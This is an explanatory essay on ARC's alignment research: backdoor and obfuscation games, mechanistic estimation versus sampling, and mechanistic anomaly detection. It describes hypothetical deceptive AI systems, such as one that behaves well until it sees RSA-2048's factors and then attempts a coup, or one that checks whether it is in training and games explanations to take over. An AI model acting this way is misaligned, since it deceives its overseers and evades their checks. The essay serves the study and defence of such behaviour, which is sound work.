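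### Opaque networks and visible training

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated functions used to prove Theorem 5.5, which shows that circuits can't be defended efficiently. ARC finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in a looser sense, meaning that it behaves differently on a few inputs and nobody can tell by examining it. Researchers still largely don't understand how most trained networks work. The theorem gives no estimate of how often training hides behaviour this way.

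Developers also have information that the defender in the game lacks, because they can record the whole training process, including the data. In the attack on circuits, the secret key K is similar information, since a defender who knew it would win. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC suggested looking at the training data, and at the model during training, to see when the backdoor is inserted.

ARC proposes four changes to the game:

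- The original function must be one that an algorithm learned from a dataset. If the attacker may alter part of the dataset, this becomes data poisoning.
- The attacker chooses the trigger, but it must satisfy a formal condition that is expensive to check.
- The attacker has a limited computational budget.
- The defender can see a record of the attacker's computation, as an analogy for watching training.

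The obfuscation attack would fail if the defender could see the attacker's computation, but what the defender sees needs to be defined carefully. If the record included the attacker receiving x*, the defender could read the trigger from it. Training has no such step, so the record would have to show how the function was produced without identifying the trigger.

### Estimates that don't trust samples

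Since 2025, ARC has worked mainly on a different formal problem, estimating a network's average output from its weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows from the structure of the computation. Such an estimate does not depend on untested inputs behaving like tested ones.

Suppose a rough analysis of a network with n-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. A sampling estimate of the average is 1, while the mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n, because nothing in the known structure links those 100 inputs to the rest. This caution matters for deceptive alignment, where good behaviour on tested inputs is weak evidence of good behaviour on others.

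ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is roughly that every network has a short explanation with which a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. In the version meant for practical use, a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, and takes about as long as training.

This version deals directly with the attack on circuits, because the explaining program gets the same random seed as the training program. If the "training" consisted of running the obfuscation attack, K would come from that seed, and the explanation could include it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by one of ARC's researchers, says the reason for watching training is that indistinguishability obfuscation could make analysis of the finished weights hopeless in the worst case.

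The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe each layer's activations by their means, covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants. They calculate these layer by layer without running any inputs through the network.

With n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, their method is about n times faster than sampling for the same error, provided the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of over 100 in some cases. Its advantage grows as the event gets rarer, which is promising for rare failures. However, these results are for random networks, which have no learned behaviour,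 hidden or otherwise.

Trained networks are much harder to understand. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do, but couldn't use this to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy that was competitive with sampling.

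### How well the formal problems fit the worry

These estimates are averages over many inputs, while the defender in the backdoor game judges a single input. The difference matters most for very rare triggers. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, discusses Christiano's example of an AI system that behaves nicely until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, and then attempts a coup. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge.

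Until someone factors the number, any distribution that developers build will give its factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of a coup under that distribution would be too small to affect training. A runtime defender has an advantage because it sees the factors when they appear in the input. ARC accepts that its methods will have to handle distributions that nobody can sample from, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for doing so.

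ARC's runtime project is *mechanistic anomaly detection*. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with the example of a model that predicts what the cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The aim is to distinguish cases where the diamond really stays in place from cases where someone tampers with the cameras. A detector would start from an explanation of why the cameras show the diamond in trusted examples, and flag any input where they show it for a different reason.

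Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, doubts that "a different reason" identifies the right cases. If an AI protected the diamond with technology that never appeared in the trusted examples, the detector would raise a false alarm. The detector could also miss a deceptive system that turns on its users for the same reason it cooperated in training, which is to gain power in the long run.

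That objection also applies to the hope that a telltale mechanism is active only on the trigger. A deceptive system might check on every input whether it is in training, so the mechanism would always be active and only the result of the check would change. A detector could still look for that result, but only if we knew where in the system to find it.

ARC often studies a simpler case in which the right answer is well defined. A slow, trusted model T and a fast, untrusted model U solve the same tasks, and the detector must flag inputs where U's answer differs from T's without taking longer than U. This is close to the backdoor game with T as f and U as f*, except that the trigger isn't chosen at random. Matolcsi thinks even this simpler problem is infeasible in the worst case. If T plays chess by searching every possible continuation and U is a strong chess network, they may often choose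 the same move, but he can't imagine matching U's activations to parts of T's search.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors on language models deliberately trained to behave oddly in some contexts. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Anomaly detection is the part of ARC's programme closest to the backdoor game, but it is also among the least developed. The 2026 overview by ARC's researcher says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

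Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks the riskiest assumption is that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network to produce it, and he gives that assumption a less than 50% chance of being true. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because training that also scores how a system reaches its answers might distinguish a cooperative system from one that imitates it on every training input, which is impossible when training scores only behaviour.

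One commenter on Christiano's post asked why a system wouldn't learn to game the explanations instead. Christiano replied that ARC would check its methods against a model that pursued a good score, including one that did so only as a step towards taking over. He conceded that the account is far from complete for properties with no good definition, such as whether the diamond is really there.
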